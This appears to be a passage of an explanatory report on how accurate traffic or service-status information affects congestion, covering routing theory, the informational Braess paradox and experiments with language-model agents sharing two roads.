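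A rate limit, the maximum number of requests a provider accepts in a given time, is more abrupt. Suppose a group of agents shares a limit of 100 requests a minute. The provider refuses none at a steady 100, but if the load alternates between 90 and 110, it refuses one in eleven during the busy minutes, and agents that try again add to the next minute's load. Warned agents that switch to a backup with such a limit can therefore cause it to refuse requests from its regular users. But if an incident lowers the limit at the provider they are leaving, each departure frees capacity for agents that stayed.

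### Drivers without navigation apps

Navigation apps provide the nearest thing to a test on real users, though not a close one. The apps tell users about everyday traffic and unfamiliar routes as well as accidents, and the non-users in most studies follow habit or road signs instead of weighing averages.

*Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) modelled Los Angeles with two classes of driver. App users take the quickest route. The others know little about small streets and, according to the slides *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications* (Thai, Laurent and Bayen, 2017), prefer big roads because they seem safe and fast. As the share of app users rose, average travel time and total distance driven both fell, but traffic grew in the cities beside the highways. The share of all users spending 10 to 20 minutes on low-capacity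 roads also rose sharply, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018). An average over all drivers doesn't show how non-users fared. But non-users who keep to the highway have fewer cars around them, while people who live on the side streets and drive there for their own trips have more.

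Cabannes models the same thing more simply. Each hour, 20,000 vehicles want to make the same trip, either on a highway with a capacity of 6,000 or on one of two smaller roads with a capacity of 2,000 each. Non-users always take the highway. App users fill one smaller road, then the other, and by the time 18 per cent of drivers have the app, all three routes take equally long. Everyone started on the highway, so non-users could only gain as app users left it.

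He also gives two examples in which how non-users fare depends entirely on which routes they knew to begin with. A hundred cars travel from A to D, through B, through C or through both. The roads from A to B and from C to D each take 1 + x/100, where x is the number of cars on the road. The roads from A to C and from B to D always take 2, and a short link from B to C takes 0.25. In the first example, non-users know only the route A–B–C–D. Without apps, everyone uses that route and the trip takes 4.25. App users switch to the two routes that avoid the link, and once half the drivers have the app, the trip takes 3.75 for everyone.

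In the second example, non-users don't know about the link. With no apps, drivers split evenly between the other two routes and the trip takes 3.5. App users find the link and take it, which puts them on both of the roads that can become congested. When half the drivers use the app, everyone's trip again takes 3.75. Traffic is the same as in the first example, with 50 cars on the link and 25 on each of the other routes, but non-users now lose 0.25 instead of gaining 0.5.

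In other models, either group can lose. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (2020) models app users who pool what they observe on the road. These users either save time at the expense of non-users or get stuck with poor information and do worse themselves. The outcome depends on how many people use the technology and on how travel times on the streets respond to traffic.

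Alexandre Bayen, who co-wrote the Los Angeles study, presented a simulation of a freeway accident in which 20 per cent of drivers used apps (Route Fifty, 2018). The drivers who left the freeway to avoid the accident backed up on the off-ramps, and the queues made the freeway itself worse. The routing model leaves out this effect because it assumes that a driver who leaves a road always relieves it. In the simulation, the departing drivers block the people who stay, so non-users can lose even though the accident has cut the road's capacity, which is the condition that should favour them.

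City-scale simulations show an effect similar to that of a curved alternative. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of vehicles that follow an app from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The other vehicles took the fastest route, with some random error. In heavy traffic, average carbon dioxide emissions per vehicle fell at first as adoption rose, but in Rome they were lowest at between 20 and 70 per cent adoption, depending on the service. When every vehicle in Rome followed Bing Maps, emissions were 9.1 per cent higher than with no apps, and when every vehicle followed Google Maps, they were 2.2 per cent higher. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent at full adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest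 that the apps in Rome sent traffic to major roads that were already busy, while those in Milan used major roads with spare capacity.

These figures average over users and non-users, and they measure emissions, which are only a rough proxy for congestion. The simulation also took its routes from typical traffic conditions to exclude accidents, so it is better evidence about the effects of giving many drivers the same advice than about the effects of early news of an incident.

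### What measurements on real roads add

Field data on non-users are scarcer. Cabannes examined the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles, where traffic leaving at one exit during weekday peak hours tripled between 2014 and 2017. Between 2014 and 2015, peak travel times rose by 20 per cent on parallel local routes but hardly changed on the freeway. If navigation apps were the cause, as he thinks likely, people already using the local routes lost time and freeway drivers saved no noticeable time. But he had no comparison area without apps and no records of individual journeys to show who was taking the detours, and some of the 2014 data may be faulty.

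Google's own early study, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), estimated from a simulation of Salt Lake City that users saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time, and 12.5 per cent where the app changed their route. These estimates don't help with this question because they cover savings for users, in the light traffic of the pandemic.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a later and much larger field experiment, in which Google Maps steered drivers away from roughly 100 congested road segments in each of 10 large US cities. For six months the researchers alternated between days with the modified routing and days with the normal one. The change affected under 2 per cent of observed trips, and the alternative routes took about as long. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2 per cent. Across all the affected segments,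 including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 per cent, and by 0.5 per cent at peak times.

Drivers benefit when a segment speeds up whether or not they use the app, so Arora and Kreidieh conclude that non-users gained too. This is good evidence for the first mechanism, in which removing a few cars from the most crowded places helps the people who remain and need not delay those on the detour much. It isn't evidence that information alone has this effect, because Google chose which trips to divert and where to send them, and the comparison was with ordinary app routing, not with a city in which nobody had an app.

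Evidence from road pricing in New York supports the same mechanism. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) compares the city with other large US cities after it began charging cars $9 to enter its central business district in January 2025. Speeds in the zone rose by 11 per cent. They also rose outside it, especially on roads often used by drivers heading for the zone, so many drivers who paid no toll had faster trips too. Cook and colleagues attribute the size of these gains to steep congestion curves, meaning that a small fall in traffic raises speeds a lot. However, a toll can take cars off the road altogether, while a warning in the routing model only moves them to another road.

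Information can sometimes also reduce the number of cars on the road. Jerch, La Nauze and Peng studied the gradual rollout of real-time public transport tracking in Google Maps across 128 transit systems. Three years after tracking was introduced, ridership per person was 14 per cent higher, and survey data showed that commuters had given up car trips. Drivers who never opened the app presumably faced less traffic, but the study didn't measure their travel times.

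None of these field studies isolates the effect of incident news on drivers who didn't receive it. Google's method of alternating days could isolate that effect if the app shared accident reports on some days and withheld them on others, and researchers recorded speeds on both the blocked road and the detours.

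## Whether spreading accurate information can raise total cost

Spreading accurate information can raise total cost even on two roads with linear cost functions. Suppose road 2 always costs 1, regardless of traffic. Road 1 costs x₁ on a good day and 1 + x₁ on a bad day, where x₁ is the share of traffic using road 1, and good and bad days are equally likely. If nobody knows which kind of day it is, road 1 costs x₁ + 0.5 on average, so half the traffic uses it and everyone's average cost is 1. If everybody knows, they all take road 1 on good days and road 2 on bad days, and everyone's cost is again 1.

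Costs are lower in between. When a share λ is informed, those users take road 1 on good days and road 2 on bad ones. The uninformed still split evenly between the roads, because that keeps the average cost of road 1 at 1. They therefore pay 1 whatever the value of λ. The informed pay (1 + λ)/2 on good days and 1 on bad days, which averages 0.75 + λ/4. The average over all users is

(1 − λ) × 1 + λ(0.75 + λ/4) = 1 − λ/4 + λ²/4.

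| Informed share | Good day | Bad day | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8125 | 1.0625 | 0.9375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On bad days the news only lowers total cost, because it gets people off road 1. On good days it only raises the total, because having half the traffic on road 1 was already optimal and informed drivers add to it. This harm starts small and grows as road 1 fills up, and beyond λ = 1/2 it outweighs the gain from bad days.

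A user who becomes informed saves (1 − λ)/4 and adds λ/4 to the combined costs of those already informed. The saving stays positive until everyone is informed, so if the information is free and open to all, everyone signs up and the whole benefit disappears. A fee worth 0.125 per trip would stop adoption at one half, where total cost is lowest. Users would be no better off, because the fee would raise an informed user's cost from 0.875 to 1, and whoever collected the fee would receive the saving.

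### Can too many drivers be informed?

The idea that a road network can have too many informed drivers dates from at least 1991. Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan simulated a congested traffic corridor that year, and Liu and Amin report that they found total cost was lowest when only some drivers had real-time information. Informed drivers did less well as their number grew, and uninformed drivers gained from other people's information. Also in 1991, Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey published a model in which drivers don't know the capacity of the roads and choose both their route and their departure time. Perfect information reduced congestion in their model, but inaccurate information could increase costs. They looked mainly at cases where either one driver or every driver was informed.

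Liu and Amin, with Galina Schwartz, worked out what happens between those extremes and concluded that once enough people are informed, wider distribution of accurate information is "ineffective at best, and otherwise socially harmful". If that were generally true, it would be a reason to stop spreading news well before everyone had it.

In their numerical example, 5,000 vehicles an hour split between two roads. Road 1 takes 19 minutes when empty, plus one minute per thousand vehicles, or three minutes per thousand during an incident. Road 2 takes 21 minutes when empty, plus two minutes per thousand vehicles. If incidents occur one day in five, the formulas give four regimes.

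| Informed share | Informed drivers | Uninformed drivers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.28 | All take road 1 on normal days and road 2 on incident days | Use both roads | Falls from 23.94 to 23.60 |
| 0.28 to 0.76 | All take road 1 on normal days, use both on incident days | Use both roads | 23.60 |
| 0.76 to 0.80 | As in the row above | All take road 2 | Rises from 23.60 to 23.64 |
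| Above 0.80 | Use both roads on both kinds of day | All take road 2 | 23.64 |

They prove in their second theorem that this pattern holds for any two such roads, except in the third regime, where total cost can rise, fall, or fall and then rise. In that regime, no uninformed driver uses road 1 and every informed driver uses it on normal days, so the share of traffic on road 1 on those days is λ. Total travel time on a normal day is lowest when that share is 73.3 per cent. The regime begins at 76 per cent, so each further informed driver raises total cost. Their formulas also imply that total cost must be rising by the end of the regime if road 1 is the shorter road when empty.

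The harm in this example is very small. Raising the informed share from 76 to 80 per cent adds 0.04 minutes to the average trip (under three seconds, or about 0.2 per cent). Informing everyone still saves 0.3 minutes compared with informing no one. The theorem supports the claim that the gains run out, but the example gives a traffic service no reason to worry about having too many users.

### Drivers who misjudge what others know

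Even that small harm depends mostly on an unusual assumption about the uninformed drivers. Liu and Amin assume that these drivers know how often incidents happen and how often informed drivers receive a warning, but treat the two as unrelated. In the example, incidents and warnings always occur together, on one day in five. The uninformed drivers think they occur together on only one day in 25, and that informed drivers receive wrong information on 32 per cent of days.

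Liu and Amin defend this as more realistic for many commuters, who don't know how accurate other people's apps are. But the uninformed then don't account for traffic easing on road 1 when informed drivers leave it during an incident. With a fifth of drivers informed, the uninformed believe both roads take 23.94 minutes on average, when road 1 actually takes 23.62. They could save a third of a minute by using it more, though a commuter might never notice such a small difference amid the usual variation in traffic.

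Under a common prior the uninformed would notice. They would then keep just over 70 per cent of their number on road 1, and until 32 per cent of drivers are informed the average time would be

23.94 − 2.07λ + 3.53λ² minutes.

This is lowest at λ = 0.29, at 23.637 minutes, compared with 23.640 minutes when everyone is informed. Informing too many people now adds less than a fifth of a second, down from about 2.6 seconds, so the mistaken belief caused roughly 94 per cent of the original harm.

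The best result with mistaken drivers, 23.60 minutes, is also better than the best result with correct ones. Selfish drivers overuse road 1 on normal days, and the mistake happens to keep some of them off it. Wider information is harmful in the original example partly because it leaves fewer drivers whose error helps everyone else.

Those people are worse off as a result. When 76 per cent of drivers are informed, the uninformed take 23.94 minutes, exactly as long as if no one were informed, while the informed take 23.49. The gap between the two times, called the relative value of information, rises from 0.15 minutes when 28 per cent are informed to 0.45 when 76 per cent are. Wu and colleagues proved that this gap can never rise as the informed group grows, but their proof requires a common prior, which these drivers don't have.

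The remaining fifth of a second comes from the roads' different lengths. If both roads took 19 minutes when empty, average time under either set of beliefs would fall as the informed share grew and then level off, so spreading the information would do no harm.

### Traffic that goes too far

The other half of the claim, that spreading information more widely eventually becomes useless, isn't general either. On the mirror-image roads, where the two roads swap roles from day to day, the average over all users is 6 − 4.5λ + λ²/2. This falls from 6 to 2 as λ rises from 0 to 1, and informing even the last few users lowers it. Liu and Amin's model excludes this case because only one of their roads has incidents and both roads always carry traffic.

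The table compares how traffic divides on each kind of day when nobody is informed, when everybody is informed, and when total cost is lowest. Each entry is the percentage of traffic on road 1, or at provider A.

| Example | Kind of day | Nobody informed | Everybody informed | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two providers | Normal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Bad | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| Two roads of equal length | Normal | 59 | 67 | 67 |
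| | Incident | 59 | 40 | 40 |
| Liu and Amin's roads | Normal | 71 | 80 | 73 |
| | Incident | 71 | 48 | 44 |
| Road 2 always costs 1 | Good | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| | Bad | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first example, full information moves traffic part of the way towards the best division, which leaves some waste but does no harm. On the roads of equal length, it moves traffic exactly to the best division. Total cost is then as low as it can be on every kind of day, so no arrangement can beat telling everyone. On Liu and Amin's roads, full information moves normal-day traffic past the best division, from 71 to 80 per cent when 73 would be ideal. In the last example, traffic starts at the best division and full information moves it far away.

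Accurate information can even move traffic further from the best division in every case. Suppose road 2 takes 10 + 10x₂ minutes, where x₁ and x₂ are the shares of traffic on each road. Half the time road 1 is short but narrow and takes 30x₁ minutes, and half the time it is long but wide and takes 15 + 10x₁. The best division puts 37.5 per cent of traffic on road 1 in both cases, so a planner directing traffic would gain nothing from knowing which case applies. When drivers don't know, 41.7 per cent take road 1 and the average trip is 15.83 minutes. If they find out, 50 per cent take it when it is narrow and 25 per cent when it is wide, and the average rises to 16.25 minutes.

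So full information can be worse than none even without the curved costs that produced that result earlier. The example requires an unusual incident that adds a fixed delay and also makes travel time on the road less sensitive to traffic. A provider's switch from a small, fast server to a large, slow one would have both effects, unlike a crash that blocks a lane.

Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Avoiding Unintended Consequences*, studied public announcements that are always true but may be vague, such as "the delay on road 1 is somewhere between these two values". Their model allows any number of parallel roads, whose costs may curve upwards. They derived a limit on how much such announcements can lower or raise total cost. The limit is the same in both directions and grows as conditions become more variable. In their simulation, more detailed announcements made traffic steadily worse.

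They also showed that an operator who combines announcements with well-designed tolls can guarantee that the announcements never raise total cost. If drivers pay for the delay they cause, they divide among the roads as a single planner would divide them, and a single planner can't do worse by learning more. On the narrow-or-wide road, such tolls would hold traffic at 37.5 per cent every day, and the announcements would do no harm.

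### Choosing whom to tell

Where tolls aren't practical, an operator can instead decide who learns what. Ambrogio and colleagues use private messages because public information, such as a road sign that everyone sees, is known to be inefficient in routing problems. Their planner privately recommends a route to each driver. Drivers know how the planner chooses, and they follow the recommendation only if it is in their interest given what they can infer from it.

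*Full Implementation via Information Design in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2025) works through a small example introduced by Das and colleagues in 2017. Route a costs 0 or 1, with equal probability, however many people use it. Route b costs 1/3 + 2y, where y is the share of people on it. With no information, one person in twelve takes b, and each person's average cost is 1/2. With full information, everyone takes a when it costs 0. When a costs 1, a third of them take b, which raises the cost of b to 1 too. Each person's average cost across the two cases is again 1/2.

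The planner can do better by dividing people into six equal groups. When a costs 0, the planner recommends a to everyone. When a costs 1, the planner recommends b to one group picked at random and a to the rest. People told to take b know that a costs 1, so they prefer b, which costs them 2/3. People told to take a should think there is a 5 in 11 chance that a costs 1. Its expected cost is then 0.455, compared with 0.485 for b, so they also follow the recommendation. The average cost is 17/36, or 0.472, which is the lowest possible.

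The planner could achieve the same total by always informing the same sixth of the population. Their average cost would be 1/3, and everyone else's would be 1/2, the same as with no information or full information. Picking a new group at random each time would instead give everybody an expected cost of 0.472. Fixing or rotating the group therefore affects who benefits but not the total cost. A provider that warned only some AI agents about a fault might likewise be keeping total delay down, but that wouldn't explain why the same customers always got the warning.

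Ambrogio and colleagues build this kind of equality into their definition of a *fair* policy, under which everyone making the same trip has the same chance of receiving each message. They work out when a fair policy can achieve the lowest possible total cost on networks where each road's travel time is a straight-line function of its traffic, and find that it often can't. In the example where road 2 always costs 1, total cost is lowest, averaging 0.875, when half the traffic takes road 1 on good days and none does on bad days. But a driver told to take road 2 would expect road 1 to cost only 0.83 on average, and would ignore the advice.

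The best split that drivers will accept puts about 65 per cent of them on road 1 on good days and 15 per cent on bad days, for an average of 0.896. That is still better than the 0.9375 from informing a fixed half of them.

A scheme like this is fragile because it leaves the drivers on road 2 exactly indifferent, so a driver who thinks good days are slightly more common than bad ones will switch to road 1. Hu and Ferguson study recommendations that people will follow even if their beliefs differ somewhat from the planner's. They prove that the lowest achievable total cost never falls, and may rise, as the planner allows for a wider range of beliefs.

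In this example, allowing for drivers who put the chance of a good day anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent raises the average from 0.896 to 0.908. If drivers must be willing to comply whatever they believe, the planner cannot improve on telling everyone the truth, and the average returns to 1.

Drivers won't settle on a worse equilibrium than the one the planner intended. Wu and colleagues showed that when every road slows with use, every equilibrium gives the same traffic. Koessler and colleagues prove that if some costs are constant, as on route a, the traffic may vary between equilibria but the expected total cost doesn't.

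All of this assumes a planner who wants to minimise total cost and whom people trust to do so. The same power to decide who hears what would let a provider favour its best customers. The theory can be used to calculate the cost of that favouritism, but it provides no other grounds for objecting to it.

### News of a new route

So far, everyone has known which routes exist, and the news has been about their condition. Information can also reveal that a route exists. A driver who doesn't know about a back road can't use it, and a customer who has never heard of a provider can't send it requests. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) model this ignorance in *Informational Braess' Paradox*. In their model, nothing about the roads themselves is uncertain, but each group of users knows only some of them and chooses the quickest route it can make from those.

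The *informational Braess paradox* occurs when a group learns of additional roads, nobody else learns anything, and that group's own trips become longer. It is named after Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that improving a road network can slow everyone down. His paradox is a special case, since building a road has the same effect as telling everyone about an existing road they didn't know about. The app users whose trips went from 3.5 to 3.75 after they found a short link are another example of the informational paradox.

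One of the paper's examples has five roads. With its numbers scaled to minutes and thousands of drivers, the trip is as follows.

| Road | Where it goes | Minutes, with x thousand drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First half of the trip | 5x |
| 2 | First half of the trip | 7.5 + 10x |
| 3 | Second half of the trip | 13.3x |
| 4 | Second half of the trip | 20 |
| Highway | The whole trip | 10x |

A group of 3,250 drivers knows roads 2 and 3 and the highway. Another 1,000 know roads 1 and 4 and the highway. In equilibrium, 750 of the first group take roads 2 and 3, the other 2,500 take the highway, and the whole second group takes roads 1 and 4. Every trip takes 25 minutes.

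Then the first group learns about road 1. Its members stop using road 2, and 1,500 of them now take roads 1 and 3. This slows road 1 enough that the second group switches to the highway, which the rest of the first group is still using. The highway now carries 2,750 drivers instead of 2,500. Every trip takes 27.5 minutes, so all drivers are 10 per cent worse off, including those who learned about road 1.

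No single driver has made a mistake, because anyone in the first group who went back to road 2 would still take 27.5 minutes. But the group would be better off if all its members could forget road 1, much as the firm that saw its competitor's output would have done better by committing not to look.

Acemoglu and colleagues then prove which networks are immune to the paradox when all drivers make the same trip. In an immune network, the paradox cannot occur, no matter what the travel times are or which drivers lack which information. A network is *linearly independent* if every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. A network is immune if and only if it consists of one or more linearly independent networks joined end to end.

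Any set of parallel roads is immune, because each road is its own route. Roads 1 to 4 alone would also be immune, because they form two sets of parallel roads in a row. The network no longer has this structure once the highway is added alongside them.

The proof that these networks are safe works by contradiction. Suppose the group that learned of new roads ends up with longer trips. Some routes became slower and the rest didn't. Users who are now worse off must previously have been on routes that became slower, and users who aren't worse off can't be on those routes now. So the slower routes together carry no more traffic than before and the other routes carry no less, which is impossible in a linearly independent network.

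The paper points out that few real road networks meet the condition, and concludes that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. That conclusion is fair, but it is little guide to how often the paradox happens. The paper shows that on any network that fails the condition, infinitely many combinations of travel times and ignorance produce the paradox, but ordinary traffic could still be far from all of them.

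The condition is also weaker if the others already know every road and the group in question learns all of them at once. The network then only has to be *series-parallel*, meaning that no two routes use the same road in opposite directions. The five roads above form such a network. If the second group had known all five from the start, its trips would have taken 23 minutes and the first group's 29. Telling the first group about all five would have shortened its trips to 27.5 minutes and lengthened the second group's to the same time.

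The theorem applies to customers choosing among interchangeable providers, because providers of the same service are like parallel roads. If a group of these customers learns of another provider, the group can't end up waiting longer as a result. This guarantee doesn't extend to a job that passes through several services, some of which other jobs also use.

The guarantee also does not cover news about road conditions. The narrow-or-wide road and its neighbour are parallel, yet everyone who learned the state of the road had a longer trip on average. A group that learns the state changes its traffic from day to day, and this variation can itself lengthen trips. Learning of a new road instead gives a group a permanent choice, and on parallel roads its members switch only until the new road is no better than their old one.

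Roman and Turrini (2019), in *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?*, show that whether information raises costs depends largely on whose costs are counted. They first extend an earlier positive result to drivers making different trips around a single ring of roads. Each driver has only two possible routes, and learning about the second can't harm the group that learns about it, as Acemoglu and colleagues had conjectured. Roman and Turrini suggest the example of people leaving a stadium where each block of seats has only one exit.

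They then measure total cost, which they consider more relevant to system designers than the cost to the learners. Spreading information can raise total cost in any network with at least two routes. Their proof uses two groups of size 1 and two roads, one with a cost of x, where x is the amount of traffic on it, and the other with a constant cost of 2. The first group knows both roads and uses the first, at a cost of 1. The second group knows only the second road and has a cost of 2, so total cost is 3. (The paper names the wrong road for the second group, but its totals are only correct with the one given here.) When the second group learns about the first road, both groups use it at a cost of 2 each, and total cost rises to 4.

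The people who received the information are no worse off, and they would have gained slightly if the second road had cost 2.1. The group that already knew bears the whole loss. This is not a paradox by Acemoglu and colleagues' definition, but by Roman and Turrini's the information did harm. If the first group complained that sharing its road raised the total cost, it would be right, even though the second group had good reason to want the information.

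The increase from 3 to 4, or one third, is also the most that full information can add when costs are straight lines. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that, with such costs, the equilibrium among fully informed users costs at most a third more than the best possible division of traffic, and partial knowledge cannot produce a lower total than that division. The same limit applies to news about conditions, because it holds separately for each kind of day. In the straight-line examples above, such news raised total cost by much less, from 0.01 per cent on Liu and Amin's roads with correct beliefs to 6.7 per cent where road 2 always costs 1. The limit is higher when costs curve upwards.

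## How AI agents behave when they share information and a resource

The theory so far assumes that many small users choose separately and end up at an equilibrium. AI agents could break both assumptions. Thousands of agents that run on one language model and read the same notice may all react the same way, even with no operator steering them. They may also stay on a crowded route when a faster one is open. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested this by having language models play routing and similar games.

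### Fifty agents on two roads

The most detailed test is *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Fifty agents commute every day on one of two identical roads. A road that carries n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so both roads take 60 minutes if traffic splits evenly, and a road that everybody uses takes 100. Because the roads are identical, the even split is both the Wardrop equilibrium and the split with the lowest average travel time. Any average above 60 minutes therefore comes from how the agents choose. Agents who chose by tossing a coin would average 60.8 minutes.

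Each agent was a separate request to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The request contained the rules, the agent's own road and travel time on each of the last five days, that day's traffic broadcast, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues compared four types of broadcast, with ten 60-day runs for each.

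| Broadcast | Travel time (minutes) | Agents taking the road that was emptier the day before | Agents changing roads each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96% | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | 69% | 66% |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 64 | 54% | 71% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 | 4% | 7% |

With no broadcast, the agents moved together. In one run, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other on the second day. All 29 then left the slower road while 19 of the other 21 stayed where they were, so the split became 2 and 48. From then on, nearly all the agents changed roads every morning. With the warning, nearly all of them stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they expected the others to leave it. In one run, the agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road in 89 per cent of the reasons they gave, though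 such reasons don't establish how a model made its choice.

The average travel time depends only on f, the share of agents who take the road that was emptier the day before:

average time = 60 + 160 × [(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f].

The first term is the time added when agents consistently favor or avoid the emptier road, and the second is the time added when that tendency varies from day to day. The two worst conditions were no broadcast, where nearly all agents headed for the emptier road (mean f = 0.96), and the warning, where nearly all avoided it (mean f = 0.04). The consistent tendency added about 34 minutes in each. Under the bare tip, it added 0.4 minutes and the daily variation added 4.

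Ezaki and colleagues also simulated agents that follow a standard learning rule, usually picking the road with the lower estimated time. Their travel time averaged 61 minutes with no broadcast and 91 when they received the previous day's travel times, because the shared information led them to pick the same road. The same broadcast cut the language-model agents' average from 96 minutes to 71, so its effect would be hard to predict without knowing how the agents respond to it.

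### Stable, but not an equilibrium

On a typical day with the warning, 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other. The 47 took 95.2 minutes each. Any one of them could have cut that to 26.4 minutes by switching alone, but on most days hardly any did. Ezaki and colleagues ran these ten populations on to day 100, and the crowding persisted in all of them. In a version with 20 agents, an agent occasionally switched to the empty road but returned to the crowded one the next day.

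Traffic can therefore stop changing without being in equilibrium. The loads on these two roads were steady even though one road took over an hour longer than the other.

Adding yesterday's times on both roads to the broadcast helped only a little when it contained both the tip and the warning. The average time fell from 95 minutes to 86, and only 13 per cent of agents took the emptier road. When the broadcast contained the tip without the warning, adding the times raised the average from 64 minutes to 80, because too many agents then followed the tip.

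The jam depended on the current message and not just on habit. In five runs, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times on day 31. At least 96 per cent of the agents took the formerly empty road that day, so the jam moved there. Over days 36 to 50, the average travel time was between 67 and 74 minutes, about the same as if the agents had received travel times from the start. The wording of the warning also affected travel times. A more forceful warning produced an average of 99.8 minutes, close to the maximum, while one of two milder rewordings produced 83.

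### Other models and more reasoning

The researchers repeated the tip and the warning with other models and with reasoning switched on. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| Model and setting | Tip (minutes) | Tip and warning (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 |
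| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Even with the tip alone, only about a quarter of Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash agents took the emptier road, and adding the warning halved that share. The warning slowed them by only 3 to 5 minutes because it also made their traffic steadier, which offset much of the delay from more agents avoiding the emptier road.

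Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini a good deal. The warning still slowed traffic in every run, but no population locked onto one road. By contrast, populations of GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, locked onto one road in all ten runs with reasoning on, whether or not they received the warning. The researchers coded the reasons GPT-6 Luna gave in one run with the tip but no warning, and 88 per cent mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, so the model seems to have inferred the content of the warning without being given it.

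An even split was a fair prediction for one model under one message but a poor one for most of the others. Neither a newer model nor more thinking reliably brought the agents closer to an even split. The instruction to consider other drivers' reactions may have encouraged the second-guessing. The experiment never put different models on the same roads, and doing so might have spread the agents out more.

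### Why it helped to warn a few

In a further experiment, some of 20 agents received the tip and the warning while the rest received yesterday's travel times.

| Agents warned, out of 20 | Travel time (minutes) | Time if each group had kept its usual lean, with no daily variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 66 |
| 5 | 65 | 60 |
| 10 | 69 | 63 |
| 15 | 80 | 74 |
| 20 | 95 | 94 |

About 70 per cent of the agents who saw travel times took the emptier road, which was too many for an even split. Warned agents almost never took it, so a few of them can offset the excess. If a share x of the agents is warned and both groups keep choosing at the same rates, the emptier road attracts 0.695 − 0.657x of the traffic, which is half when x is about 0.30. This calculation gives roughly the right share to warn, but actual travel times near the minimum were about five minutes longer than predicted because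 the split still varied from day to day. With 50 agents, the lowest time was 63.5 minutes, when 12 of them were warned.

This curve resembles those in routing theory where total travel time is lowest when only some drivers are informed, but it has a different cause. In the theory, the waste comes from sensible choices by drivers with accurate news. In this experiment, the dip appears only because two groups make opposite mistakes. The roads never change and the warning doesn't report any incident, so the warned agents aren't informed in the earlier sense. The equilibrium is 60 minutes however many agents receive the warning, so the theory predicts a flat line.

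A provider therefore couldn't adopt "warn a quarter of the agents" as a rule, because the best share depends on the errors a particular model makes under a particular message. Claude Haiku agents given the bare tip already tended to avoid the emptier road, so warning some of them would only have added to the imbalance. The reported times are averages over all 20 agents, so they don't show whether the warned or the unwarned agents had shorter trips.

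### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in twelve groups of 20 for 40 days. Trips averaged 62.0 minutes in the half of the groups that saw the previous day's travel times and 61.8 minutes in the half that saw the tip with the warning. Both averages are about what a group of that size would get by tossing coins. With the same two messages, populations of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

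The people managed this without agreeing on a strategy. Under the warning, some followed the tip nearly every day and others nearly always avoided it, so about half the group took each road. By contrast, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip on fewer than one day in ten, compared with only 11 of 120 people. The variety in people's habits is a plausible reason for their even split, although the experiment didn't isolate its effect. The comparison with the agents is also imperfect, because the people earned a bonus for short trips and their instructions didn't ask them to think about how others would react.

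Another 240 people then shared the roads with AI agents in 24 groups of 20, and every group received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Agents among the 20 players | Everyone (minutes) | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

With 5 agents, the people could balance the traffic between the two roads, and nobody was better off than anybody else. With 15 agents on one road, the people couldn't balance it even if they all took the other. If they all did, they would take 40 minutes and the agents 80, which is close to what happened. The people took the emptier road 62 per cent of the time in the first few days and 95 per cent in the last ten. They probably learned to do this from their own travel times, since they had a poor idea of who they were playing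 with. When a quarter of the players were agents, people guessed on average that 63 per cent were.

With 15 agents, the two kinds of player ended up 37 minutes apart even though everyone read the same message, so the gap had nothing to do with access to information. If each agent had been working for a customer, the customers who delegated the choice would have lost, and people who chose for themselves would have gained from their doing so. The average of 71 minutes over all players would hide this, because it looks like a large improvement on the 96 minutes in the all-agent groups.

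The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Traffic was more uneven with 15 agents than with 5 in all eight sets of groups, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times if the sets were independent. But several sets shared a recruitment session, and when the researchers accounted for that, the result was no longer statistically significant. Even so, every group with 15 agents had more uneven traffic than every group with 5 or 10.

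### Copies of one model choose alike

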